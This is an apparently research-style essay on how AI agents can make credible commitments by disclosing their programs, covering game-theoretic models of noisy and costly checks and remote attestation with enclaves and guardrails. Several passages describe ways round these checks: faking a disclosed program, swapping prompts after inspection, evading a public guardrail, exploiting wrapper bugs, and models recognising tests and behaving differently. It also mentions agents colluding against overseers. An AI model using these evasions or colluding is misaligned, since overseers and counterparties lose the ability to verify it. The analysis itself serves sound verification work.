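Even under full transparency, cooperation could survive when only some programs checked their opponents carefully. In 955 of 1,000 simulated populations, DupocBot ended up alongside both the program that always cooperates and the one that copies how its opponent treats an unconditional cooperator. But in every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player used DupocBot with a probability of at least one ninth. Without DupocBot, other programs in the set could exploit the trusting ones.

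We can probably learn little about real agents from the exact thresholds, because the programs tested are only a few lines long and very different from a language model. The results also depend on which programs the researchers included. When they added two programs that each defect only against one particular opponent, the share of populations reaching full cooperation under full transparency fell from 100% to 97.5%. They did not repeat this test under partial transparency.

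A more serious limit for B is that the owners in the experiment could choose only from the fixed set, so none of them could write a new defector designed to produce the same signal as DupocBot. A real owner could try, and if the attempt succeeded completely, the theorem about undetectable deviations would apply instead of the thresholds. The beliefs also depend only on the opponent's program, so the model leaves out a check that catches the same fake only some of the time.

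Some results depend on an assumption about what DupocBot can prove. One of the simulating programs cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot would defect against an unconditional defector. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove that its own search for a proof fails against that defector, and nobody knows whether such a proof is within the cap on proof length. For their main results, Duclaux and colleagues assume that it isn't. When they assumed that it is, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperation also appeared in separate ranges of low transparency. They therefore don't claim a single threshold in that case. They also leave open whether more transparency supports more cooperation in general.

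For their own concern, collusion against human overseers, a low threshold is bad news.

### Players who think others can read them

Economists had already studied partial readability in people. Game theory usually assumes that players are *opaque*, meaning that if one player changes its mind, the others' choices stay the same. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) instead consider *translucent* players, who believe that the others might notice the change and react. They show that common belief in rationality then rules out far fewer strategies. The first step rules out a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of another strategy. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the best result of cooperating is 2 and the worst result of defecting is 0, so rational translucent players may cooperate.

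*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) expresses this as a formula. A player intends to cooperate and believes the other player will cooperate with probability β. It also believes that if it switches to defection, the other will notice with probability α and defect too. With the payoffs used here, cooperating yields 3β − 1 on average and defecting yields 3β(1 − α), so cooperating is at least as good when αβ ≥ 1/3.

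Both of the simple thresholds above are special cases of this condition. If the other player is sure to notice a switch, α is 1 and β must be at least 1/3, which is the threshold for B's belief in A. If the other player is sure to cooperate unless it notices a switch, β is 1 and α must be at least 1/3, which is the minimum detection rate that makes faithfulness worthwhile when faking is free and the check never rejects a faithful agent.

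Under this formula, two moderate doubts can together rule out cooperation. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A will cooperate and a 50% chance that A would notice a defection, the product is 0.25 and B should defect. If B were certain of one, a 50% chance of the other would be enough. If the two probabilities are equal, each must be at least about 0.58 for B to cooperate.

Capraro and Halpern wanted to explain why people cooperate in experiments where defecting pays more. They cite a study by Shafir and Tversky (1992) in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did when they didn't. The formula predicts more defection when the choice is known, because a choice already made can't change in response to one's own, so α is 0. But people in laboratory experiments usually play anonymously through computers, where nobody can see their faces. Capraro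 and Halpern suggest that they carry over from everyday life a belief that others can read them, which is "arguably inappropriate" in the laboratory. In a later version of the paper, Capraro and Halpern (2016) add evidence that people overestimate how readable they are. Liars, for example, think their lies are easier to detect than they are.

Capraro and Halpern don't claim that translucency is the only explanation for the patterns in the games they study. A model in which people care about everyone's total payoff, and about whoever does worst, accounts for the same patterns.

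In the formula, α and β are a player's beliefs, which may be wrong. A player who wrongly believes that others can read it will cooperate, and an opponent who knows the belief is false can defect and get a payoff of 3. For an AI agent, α could be the measured detection rate of an actual check. The agent's owner would then have evidence for α, but only for the kinds of fake that someone has tried.

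All these calculations hold the other side's behaviour fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, raised this objection to Gauthier's argument that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser. He argued that Gauthier's argument works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, because the others in the model don't choose their dispositions rationally. The detection threshold of 0.37 has the same weakness, because it assumes that B checks A every time and cooperates after every pass. B might save effort by checking less once most agents are faithful.

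## Does commitment keep its value when others adapt to imperfect checks?

Even if B checks A every time, it may have no reason to act on the result. If B is sure that A is faithful, it will attribute a failed check to error and cooperate anyway, so A can defect without losing anything. Economists found this problem in the 1990s in a simpler setting where one player moves first and the other sees the move imperfectly.

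### A first move seen through noise

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and the other sees that move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the first assumption and dropped the second. In his example, a leader and a follower each choose between S and C, named after the economists Stackelberg and Cournot. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, with the leader's first in each cell.

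| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader plays C, which gives it 1 more than S whatever the follower does. The follower does best by matching the leader, so it plays C too, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader should play S. The follower then matches it and the leader gets 5, so being able to commit is worth 1 to the leader.

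Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's move, and the signal is right 99% of the time. The leader can no longer play S for certain in equilibrium. A follower who expects S will treat a signal of C as an error and play S after either signal, so the leader could switch to C and get 6. The leader can still play C for certain in equilibrium. The follower then plays C whatever the signal, and both get 4, as they would if the leader had not moved first.

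The argument holds even if the signal is wrong only once in a million times. In *pure* strategies, where nobody randomises, any noise of this kind removes the leader's whole advantage.

### Equilibria with some randomness

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. The game also has a *mixed* equilibrium, in which players randomise, and its outcome is close to that of full commitment when the noise is small.

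With a signal that is right 99% of the time, the leader in this equilibrium plays S 99% of the time. A signal of C is then equally likely to be a true report of C or a false report of S, so the follower does equally well with either move. It plays S after about 49% of such signals, which makes S and C equally good for the leader. The leader averages 4.99, almost the 5 it would get if the signal were always right. A second mixed equilibrium, in which the leader plays S only 1% of the time, gives it about 4.01. Turocy finds that the high-commitment equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

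The leader keeps its advantage here only by being slightly unreliable. The follower pays attention to the signal because the leader sometimes actually plays C.

Later work found that this reassurance holds in many other games, but not all. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that when several leaders and followers play and observation is slightly noisy, the game usually still has an outcome close to at least one of those under perfect observation, though this can fail when payoffs are exactly tied. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) shows that when leaders must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price, no mixed equilibrium comes close to the outcome under perfect observation. An AI agent whose owner rents the model from a provider is in a somewhat similar position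 to these leaders.

### A test in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a version of Bagwell's game for money. The signal was wrong 0%, 1% or 10% of the time, and 20 leaders and 20 followers played at each level. They played five rounds and never met the same partner twice. Another session with 10% noise had 11 pairs and ran for ten rounds.

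| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders playing S in the first round | Leaders playing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that leaders will give up on S once there is any noise, but leaders facing noise played S more often as they gained experience. Without noise, leaders played S less often over time. This seems to have come from boredom, since several switched away from S for no apparent reason.

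The followers' behaviour explains the result. In the pure equilibrium they should ignore the signal and always play C, but they played C in only 16 of the 212 cases where the signal was S. They treated the signal as if it were the leader's actual move, and the leaders learned to rely on that.

This is encouraging for commitment in general, but it doesn't help B much. B meets A only once, so the first round is the most relevant, and most leaders did play C in the first round with 10% noise. The signal's errors were also random, determined by drawing numbered chips from an urn, whereas an owner who fakes a disclosure tries to make it wrong exactly when it matters.

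### The same problem with a checked program

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving first does not by itself help A, because B does best by defecting whatever A does. A benefits from committing to run its disclosed program, which cooperates exactly when B does. The noisy signal is B's check on that program. The following calculation extends the previous section's simple model and does not come from the literature.

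Suppose B's check is free and rejects 90% of fakes (*d* = 0.9) and 5% of faithful agents (*f* = 0.05). If A is certain to be faithful, every rejection is a false alarm, so B should ignore rejections, but then A should cheat. If A is certain to cheat, B should defect whatever the check shows. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is therefore mutual defection.

There is also a mixed equilibrium in which 10% of agents are fakes. Of 1,000 agents, 900 are faithful and 45 of those fail the check, while 90 of the 100 fakes fail. A third of the agents that fail are faithful, which is the threshold at which B is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. B cooperates with every agent that passes and with about 62% of those that fail. At that rate, A does equally well by faking or being faithful. A averages 1.96 and B averages 1.70, so they keep most of the value of cooperation.

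The false rejection rate matters more here than it did when the share of fakes was fixed. If the check rejected only one faithful agent in 200, the share of fakes in this equilibrium would fall from 10% to about 1%. If it never rejected a faithful agent, Bagwell's problem would disappear. A rejection would then prove that A is a fake, so B would have reason to act on it even if B had expected A to be faithful. A could always be faithful in equilibrium as long as the check caught at least a third of fakes.

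Noise that only hides information also does less damage than noise that misleads. In the experiments in *Noisy leadership* (Gueth, Muller and Spiegel, 2006), followers either saw the leader's move perfectly or saw nothing. Leaders gained more from moving first when followers were more likely to see the move, although they gained less than theory predicts.

Commitment can also keep its value if B has a lasting reason to doubt A. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) reconsiders Bagwell's problem when leaders know something about themselves that followers don't. In the example with *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, suppose that between 10% and 95% of owners will fake regardless of the check, perhaps because they can't control what their provider runs. B then does best to reject every agent that fails the check, because at least two thirds of the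 failures are fakes. The remaining owners know this, so they do best to be faithful.

### Commitments to behave at random

An agent may also commit to a probability instead of a definite action. If A's program cooperates with probability *q* whenever B cooperates, then B averages 3*q* − 1 by cooperating and A averages 3 − *q*. A does best with the lowest *q* that B will accept, which is one third, and then averages about 2.67.

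That is a bad choice if B has to estimate *q* from a limited record of A's behaviour. B would underestimate it about half the time and defect, leaving A with 0. If A chooses 0.4 instead, it gives up less than 0.07 when B cooperates and gets a margin for error. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, prove that outside games of pure conflict, the best random commitment under perfect observation usually fails under even a tiny amount of uncertainty. They also show how to move the commitment slightly towards what the follower wants, so that the leader's payoff approaches the ideal as the number of observations grows. However, they assume that followers believe the leader will stick to its commitment.

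### Checks that use resources

So far B's check has taken no effort. If it takes some, B may not look at all. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including well-known models of competing firms, even a small cost of observing the leader's move makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if nobody could observe it. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't bother to check, and a leader whom nobody watches has no reason to keep its commitment. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational, which fits how Huck and Müller's students behaved.

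The outcome is better in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a conditional program. Suppose A's program can read B's perfectly, so only B has doubts. B can cooperate without checking, defect without checking, or run a perfect check that lowers B's payoff by *c* and then cooperate only if A is faithful.

B gains from checking only when A is a fake, because the check then saves it from getting S instead of P. If a share *x* of agents are fakes, checking gains B *x*(P − S) on average and costs it *c*. B is willing to mix between checking and trusting only if these are equal, so

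*x* = *c*/(P − S).

A faithful A always gets R. A fake gets T if B trusts it and P if B checks. If B checks with probability *y*, faking and faithfulness are equally good for A when R = (1 − *y*)T + *y*P, so

*y* = (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, the share of fakes equals *c*, and B checks one time in three. If *c* = 0.1, then 10% of agents are fakes, A gets 2 on average, and B gets 1.7.

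Lowering *c* reduces the share of fakes but doesn't make B check more often. The checking rate depends only on A's payoffs, because checking serves to remove A's temptation. If T were 10, B would have to check 80% of the time. The share of fakes depends only on *c* and B's payoffs. If being exploited gave B −20 instead of −1, only 0.5% of agents would be fakes at *c* = 0.1, because B would otherwise check every time. B's possible loss affects A's honesty here, unlike when the check was automatic, because B decides whether to check. Frank's population of honest people and opportunists reaches a similar balance.

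This equilibrium exists only if *c* is at most 2/3. Above that, B does better by defecting without checking. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every positive *c*, because B has no reason to check if it expects every agent to be a fake.

At *c* = 0.1, B loses 0.3 compared with the 2 it would get from an agent it could trust completely. Checks account for only about 0.03 of this loss. The fakes cause the rest, partly through the deals that B has to refuse. B would do much better if it could bind itself to check, say, 34% of agents at random. A would then always be faithful, and B would average about 1.97. But B has a commitment problem too, because once A is always faithful, each check is a waste and B will be tempted to skip it.

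### Paying to simulate the other player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies checks in games generally. One player, the simulator, can give up *c* of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, and then makes its best reply.

The main example is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 and can hand it to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If Bobble has told it to defect, it takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble defects with high probability in every equilibrium, so Alice keeps her money in the bank. Bobble then shares some of the assistant's source code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and see what it will do.

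The two formulas above also apply here. Alice stands to lose $100,000, so Bobble defects with probability 7/100. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and $150,000 by cheating successfully, so Alice simulates with probability 125/150, or 5/6. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. As before, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice walks away without simulating.

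Kovařík and colleagues show that some of this holds in every such game. As *c* changes, the simulator's strategy stays constant and the other player's changes linearly, except at a finite number of points where the equilibrium jumps. If *c* is high enough, the simulator never simulates. If *c* is negative, so that simulating adds to the simulator's payoff, it always simulates, and the other player is in the position of a leader whose move everyone sees.

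They also prove that when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that uses few resources lets both players do better than in any equilibrium without it. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't meet this condition, because B's best reply to cooperation is still to defect.

In other games, simulation can hurt either player or both. It can never help the simulated player when one player's gain is the other's loss. More surprisingly, it can hurt the simulator, as in this game, where the simulator's payoff is listed first.

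| | Other player chooses L | Other player chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator chooses U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator chooses D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player chooses L, which is better for it whatever the simulator does, and the simulator replies with D and gets 2. If the simulator simulates the other player first, the other player can choose R and rely on the simulator to see this and reply with U. This raises the other player's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers the simulator's from 2 to 1, even when nothing is deducted from the simulator's payoff for simulating and it can choose not to.

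Simulation hurts both players when their cooperation depends on a secret. In another example, two people could start a successful business together, and one would protect her share of the profits with a password. If the other can simulate her choice of password, he can steal the money, so she refuses to join the business. An AI agent that discloses all its code may also disclose its passwords and bargaining limits.

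Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes only one player can simulate, and that the simulation is perfectly reliable and predicts even the outcomes of random choices. They also acknowledge that the shared code might be fake or out of date, and that the agent might be able to distinguish simulation from reality. Cooper and colleagues study one family of simulating programs that can't make this distinction by design. A program in this family has no way to detect how many further levels of simulation lie above it, so it can't determine whether its own output is the real move, but an owner who wants to cheat has no reason to submit such a program.

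### Instructions that an owner can replace in secret

Economists had already studied a similar problem, with changed contracts instead of changed code. A firm can publish a contract that rewards its manager for competing aggressively, hoping that rivals will back off. Michael Katz asked in 1991 whether contracts that rivals can't observe still work as commitments. In 1995 Bernard Caillaud, Bruno Jullien and Pierre Picard studied contracts that firms announce in public and can then renegotiate in secret.

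Suppose the leader in Bagwell's game hires a manager and publishes a contract that pays him only if he plays S. If the contract is binding, the follower plays S, and the leader gets 5 before paying the manager. Now suppose the leader can secretly replace it with a contract that pays the same wage only for C. The follower has seen only the public contract and still plays S, so the leader gets 6. A follower who understands this ignores the public contract and plays C, and both players get 4. The secret replacement is the delegation version of the undetectable deviations in the previous section.

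The public contract remains credible if the leader would lose more than the 1 it would gain by secretly replacing it. The loss might be that large with a human manager, who has to agree to the new terms and may demand more money or tell someone. A language model usually follows whatever system prompt its owner loads, so a public contract with an AI agent lacks one safeguard that a contract between people can have.

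A player's actions are often partly visible and partly hidden. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, considers security games, in which a defender chooses how to protect several targets and an attacker watches before choosing one to attack. The standard analysis treats the defender as fully committed because it assumes the attacker can watch long enough to learn the defender's whole pattern. Conitzer asks what happens if the attacker can observe only some aspects of the defender's actions. A is in a similar position to the defender if B can inspect A's main program but not the subagents it uses. A is committed on the part B can see, but B has to assume that A will do whatever is best for A on the rest.

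### When nobody knows who can keep a promise

Owners may also differ in how tempted they are to break a commitment. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies what happens when only the party making the promise knows how strong the temptation is. That party, the principal, offers a contract, and the agent (in the economic sense) chooses how much to do in response. The principal then either honours the contract or takes a default option. The principal has more *commitment power* when the default option is less attractive.

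Li's main example is a firm that borrows money. The firm offers an interest rate *r*, and an investor lends an amount *i*. The loan is worth 2*i* to the firm, which owes *i* + *ri*. If the firm doesn't repay, a court seizes its assets and gives them to the investor, so a firm with large assets has more to lose by defaulting. Lending *i* costs the investor *i* + *i*²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. An investor who is sure of repayment maximises its profit, *ri* − *i*²/2, by lending *i* = *r*.

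Suppose a strong firm has assets of 1 and a weak one has assets of 0.1. If investors can tell them apart, the strong firm offers 50% interest, borrows 0.5, repays 0.75 and gains 0.25. The weak firm would default on a debt that size. The highest rate it can credibly offer is about 9.2%. At that rate, it borrows 0.092, owes 0.1 and gains about 0.083.

Now suppose investors can't tell the firms apart but know that 80% are strong. In one equilibrium, both kinds offer 50% and investors, fearing default, lend only 0.2. Strong firms repay and gain 0.1. Weak firms default, lose their assets and gain 0.3. Both gains exceed the 0.083 that a weak firm gets when everyone knows it is weak.

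Li argues that this equilibrium is unstable. If a firm unexpectedly offered slightly less than 20%, an investor who was sure of repayment would lend almost 0.2. A strong firm would then gain about 0.16 instead of 0.1, because it would borrow nearly as much at a much lower rate. A weak firm never pays the interest, so the slightly smaller loan would leave it with slightly less than its usual 0.3. Only a firm that intends to repay could benefit from making this offer, so the investor should trust it. Game theorists call this rule the *Intuitive Criterion*: the investor should not attribute an unexpected offer to a type of firm that would lose by making it no matter what the investor believed.

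The strong firms therefore abandon the 50% rate. But they can't settle on 20%, because weak firms would copy the offer and default. The only stable outcome is for both kinds to offer 9.2% and gain 0.083. A strong firm that would gain 0.25 if investors could see its assets gains the same as the weakest firm.

Li proves this for a general class of contracts. Every type of principal earns what the least committed type would earn if everyone knew its type. The proportions of types make no difference, so the result holds even if only one firm in a thousand is the least committed type. A version of the result also holds when default destroys value, as when a government agency refuses to pay a supplier and incurs a fine that compensates nobody. If the principal would rather make no deal than accept the least committed type's terms, the market shuts down.

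Information about commitment power helps only if it raises the worst case. Ruling out the weakest firms improves the terms for everyone left, but raising the share of strong firms from 80% to 99% changes nothing. Li applies this to credit ratings that sort borrowers into bands and predicts that each borrower will get the terms that suit the weakest borrower in its band.

There are reasons not to take the result too literally. Without the Intuitive Criterion, many other equilibria remain, including the one at 50%, which is better for both kinds of firm and for the investor. The criterion selects the outcome that every type of principal likes least. Li also notes that earlier papers on repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion about hidden commitment power. Huck and Müller's students ignored simpler strategic reasoning, so people probably would not reliably follow this argument.

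### How much of Li's argument applies to programs?

An AI agent's commitment power is how much its owner would lose by overriding the disclosed program. Some owners can swap a file on their own machine and lose nothing, while others would have to break into hardware that somebody else controls. B usually can't tell which kind of owner it faces. As in lending, an owner who plans to cheat wants to look like one who can't. An agent that is going to defect doesn't care how generous its disclosed program is, just as a firm that is going to default doesn't care about the interest rate.

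But the step that makes the 50% equilibrium collapse doesn't apply to a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Strong firms break away because investors' doubts reduce how much they lend. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B can only cooperate or defect, so if it thinks A is likely enough to be faithful, it cooperates fully. A faithful A then gets the same 2 that it would get if B had no doubts, so it gains nothing by proving itself. It also has no interest rate to lower as proof. Li's result therefore doesn't overturn the earlier finding that B can cooperate with a mixed population of agents.

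If B can choose how much to put at risk, such as how much money or data to hand over, an owner whom B could safely trust with a large deal may get only the small deal that B could safely offer the least dependable owner. If some owners can override their agents without losing anything, there may be no deal small enough to keep them honest.

Two of Li's other assumptions fit program games badly. Li's principal decides whether to honour the contract after seeing what the other party has done, but there is no such decision when a program runs as disclosed. Li also assumes that the principal can't prove its type before contracting, but agents that disclose their code are trying to prove it. If B can verify that A's owner can't override the program, A's commitment power is no longer hidden.

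### Which model fits which mismatch

The right model depends on who causes the mismatch between the disclosed and running programs, and on what B can observe.

| Mismatch | Model that fits | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A provider or an altered compiler changes the program without A's owner knowing | A fixed probability that A is unfaithful | B compares the probability with a threshold set by the payoffs |
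| A's owner swaps the model or prompt, and B's test sometimes rejects faithful agents | Noisy observation (Bagwell; van Damme and Hurkens) | Perfect faithfulness is not an equilibrium, but a small share of fakes can be |
| A's owner swaps the program, and B can find out by spending resources | Costly checks (Kovařík and colleagues) | The share of fakes rises with the cost of a check |
| A's owner or the agent itself changes the program after the last inspection and leaves no trace | Secretly replaceable contracts | Disclosure achieves nothing unless making the change costs A more than it gains |
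| Hidden subagents act beside the disclosed program | Partial commitment (Conitzer) | B can rely only on the part of A's conduct that it can see |
| The program acts partly at random, and B has seen only a sample of its behaviour | Limited observation (Muthukumar and Sahai) | A should offer B slightly more than the minimum B would accept |
| Owners differ, unknown to B, in how easily they can override their agents | Hidden commitment power (Li) | If B can vary how much it risks, every owner may get the terms that suit the least committed |

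## What does remote attestation prove, and what does it leave unproved?

If A computes the hash of its own program, it can later run a different program and keep sending B the old hash. *Remote attestation* instead has the processor hash the program as it loads and sign the result with a key designed to be inaccessible to the machine's owner. B can then check remotely which software the machine started.

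The processor also has to stop the owner from altering the program afterwards. It does this with a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an isolated area designed to keep out even the machine's operator. The protected program and its memory form an *enclave*. On current servers, an enclave is often a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE lets different parties run the chip, secure it and control the data. For example, a cloud company can run the chip while Intel or AMD secures it and a customer controls the data.

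### One attestation, step by step

Suppose A's owner has disclosed the copy-matching program, and B wants evidence that A runs it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's chips provide such evidence. Intel's chips work much the same way.

A's owner starts the program in an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the rest of the machine never receives, and it detects attempts to change that memory from outside. AMD's design assumes that the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on the host, may be malicious. So even if A's owner controls all the ordinary software on the machine, the owner can't edit the program while it runs.

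As the enclave loads, a small security processor on the same chip hashes the enclave's initial contents. This hash is called the *measurement*. If A's owner had changed one line of the program, the measurement would be different.

B now sends A a new random number as a challenge, and the program puts it into a field of the attestation report reserved for the program's own data. On Intel's chips, this field holds 64 bytes (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025, *Proof of Cloud*). Because the number is new each time, A can't reuse an old report.

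The security processor signs the report, which contains the measurement, B's number and the version numbers of the chip's firmware. B checks the signature against a chain of certificates that leads back to the manufacturer. On AMD's chips, the signing key derives from a secret fixed during manufacturing, and AMD certifies the matching public key. A valid signature shows that a genuine AMD chip made the report, provided nobody has stolen the key.

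B then compares the measurement with the one it expects. B can calculate the expected value by building the disclosed program itself, if the build is reproducible.

B also needs to know that it is talking to the enclave and not to another program presenting the enclave's report. So the program in the enclave creates a new key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the same field as B's random number. B then accepts only a connection secured with that key. Sakurai warns in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that designs that bind only the random number are weak, because an attacker can pass along the genuine report and secretly read the conversation.

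The same key helps with two problems from earlier sections. If B accepts a move from A only when it is signed with this key, a second program on A's machine can't send a different move, because it doesn't have the key. A's owner also can't replace the enclave between noon and three without losing the key, as long as the program never lets the key leave the enclave. This works when the move is a message, but in the disk-space version of the dilemma, a second process could still fill the disk.

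### Attesting a model on graphics processors

Large language models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so an attestation that covers only the main processor leaves out most of the computation. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the procedure to NVIDIA's H100. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings, including whether its confidential mode is on, and produces a signed token. The program in the main enclave includes this token in its own evidence and adds hashes of the model and data it uses to the signed report. B can then compare the hash of the weights in use with the hash of the weights A disclosed.

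Data also has to travel safely between chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's system encrypts the link between the main processor and the GPU, and the links among GPUs.

One test compared protected and unprotected runs on the same server, which had eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Protection slowed a language model by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, and by 30% to 40% in some configurations with standard software. Most of the difference came from how the software sends work to the GPU. Each instruction takes about 12 millionths of a second longer to send under protection, and unoptimised software may send hundreds for every step of text generation. Bundling these instructions in advance avoids most of the delay. Training was 10% to 13% slower because the GPUs exchange more encrypted data.

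Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. They assumed the protection works and did not measure how long it takes to start an enclave or produce a report. Chantasantitam and colleagues found a loss of under 11% for common operations on the older H100.

Start-up time matters for agents that create subagents as they work. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports that one protected virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start. The paper's system, Omega, avoids this delay by running many agents inside a single protected machine and isolating them from each other.

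### Vouching for code that stays private

A's owner can keep A's passwords and bargaining limits secret by loading a public auditor program into the enclave and giving it A's code as a secret input. The auditor inspects the code and outputs only its verdict. B knows what the auditor does because its source is public, and the attestation report shows that the verdict came from that auditor.

Chantasantitam and colleagues describe a system for *property attestation*, which lets a developer show how a model scored on a test, or which dataset it was trained on, without revealing the model or the data.

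To play the Prisoner's Dilemma, both owners could load their private programs into one enclave that runs a public referee program. The referee would give each program the other's text, run both and output only the two moves. This would recreate the shared computer in Tennenholtz's model without either owner seeing the other's code. Both owners could also use programs such as FairBot.

A verdict is only as reliable as the auditor's method. If the auditor tests a private language model on sample situations, the model may recognise the test and behave differently. B would then have strong evidence that the test took place but only weak evidence about what A will do.

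### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example of this approach. The system, Proof-of-Guardrail, is for developers who say their agent uses a *guardrail*, a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls and answers and blocks harmful ones. Users normally have to take the developer's word for this, because the agent runs on the developer's account and its prompts are private.

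The measurement covers an image containing a small Linux kernel, supporting software, the open-source guardrail and a wrapper program. After the image starts, the wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to everything that passes through it. The enclave can then sign a document containing the measurement and a hash of the user's question and the agent's answer. Anyone with the open-source code can check this document without contacting the developer.

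Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and using GPT-5.1 as its model. They tried tampering with it in three ways:

| Change | Detected |
|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | 10 of 10 |
| One random byte of the signed document | 100 of 100 |
| The answer shown to the user | 100 of 100 |

These results show that the checks work as designed, but not how often B would catch a determined cheater. A cheating owner would change the private agent, which nobody measures, and leave the measured image and the signed answers alone.

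The system increased response times by about 34% on average. In one test, generating an answer took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, and in another, a fact-checking guardrail took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0. Signing the document took about 0.1 seconds, and the user could check it in about 0.005 seconds.

The server cost 19.2 cents per hour instead of 1.04 cents, or 18.5 times as much, because the enclave needs a larger machine to hold the guardrail and all its supporting software in memory. An honest owner would pay only about $4.36 more per day.

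Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. In their tests, the content guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe material, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can study it and design an agent that gets harmful answers past it. Their example is a financial news agent that presents a valid proof while giving users misleading advice.

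The private agent might also find a bug in the wrapper that lets it run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompts, not executable code, from the developer. This makes such an exploit less likely, but the developer can still prompt the agent to defect.

The demonstration on Telegram has another gap, because its signed document covers the agent's answer but not the question. In a negotiation using this version, A could get a signed "I will cooperate" in one conversation and show it to B in another. The full design prevents this by including the question in the signed document, and the question could contain B's random number.

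### What a valid report leaves open

Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the program that A discloses contains a hidden rule to defect, the measurement will still match, because the rule is part of that program, so B still has to predict what the program will do.

Attestation also doesn't cover what happens outside the enclave. In Proof-of-Guardrail, the main model runs on an outside company's servers. The wrapper can check that it has reached the company's genuine service, but not which model produced the answer. If the company substituted a different model, as Zhang and colleagues found some resellers doing, the attestation report would still be valid. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about information from websites. A trusted computer can show that a program took a weather report from a particular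 site, but not that the report is correct. If A's program bases its move on such information, whoever controls the source can influence the move.

AMD's measurement covers only what the enclave contained at launch, so it misses software loaded later. Rezabek and colleagues explain that Intel's chips also have registers where software can record components as it loads them. B can rely on those records only if the software already running makes them accurately. Omega, a system by Bodea and colleagues, gives each agent an identity that covers its model, add-on weights, tools and the other agents it works with. They still assume that each component continues to behave as measured after the check, and they don't try to defend against someone taking it over later.

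An attestation report covers only one enclave, so B cannot use it to detect a hidden subagent running on any other machine that A's owner uses. B can require A's move to carry the enclave's signature, but many real agreements involve conduct that no enclave controls, such as keeping data secret or not dealing with a competitor.

The owner can also switch the enclave off, and AMD's design doesn't guarantee that a program will keep running. This matters a great deal when defecting means doing nothing. In the disk-space dilemma, A's owner could show B a valid report, wait for B to open its disk, and then switch off A's enclave before it opens A's disk. A would get 3 without any change to its program. B could refuse to act until A has acted, but A's program might also be waiting for B.

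### When the hardware fails

Asad and colleagues write that SEV-SNP "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". B no longer has to trust all the software on A's machine, but it has to trust the manufacturer's chip design, firmware and handling of keys. Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign a false report that passes every check.

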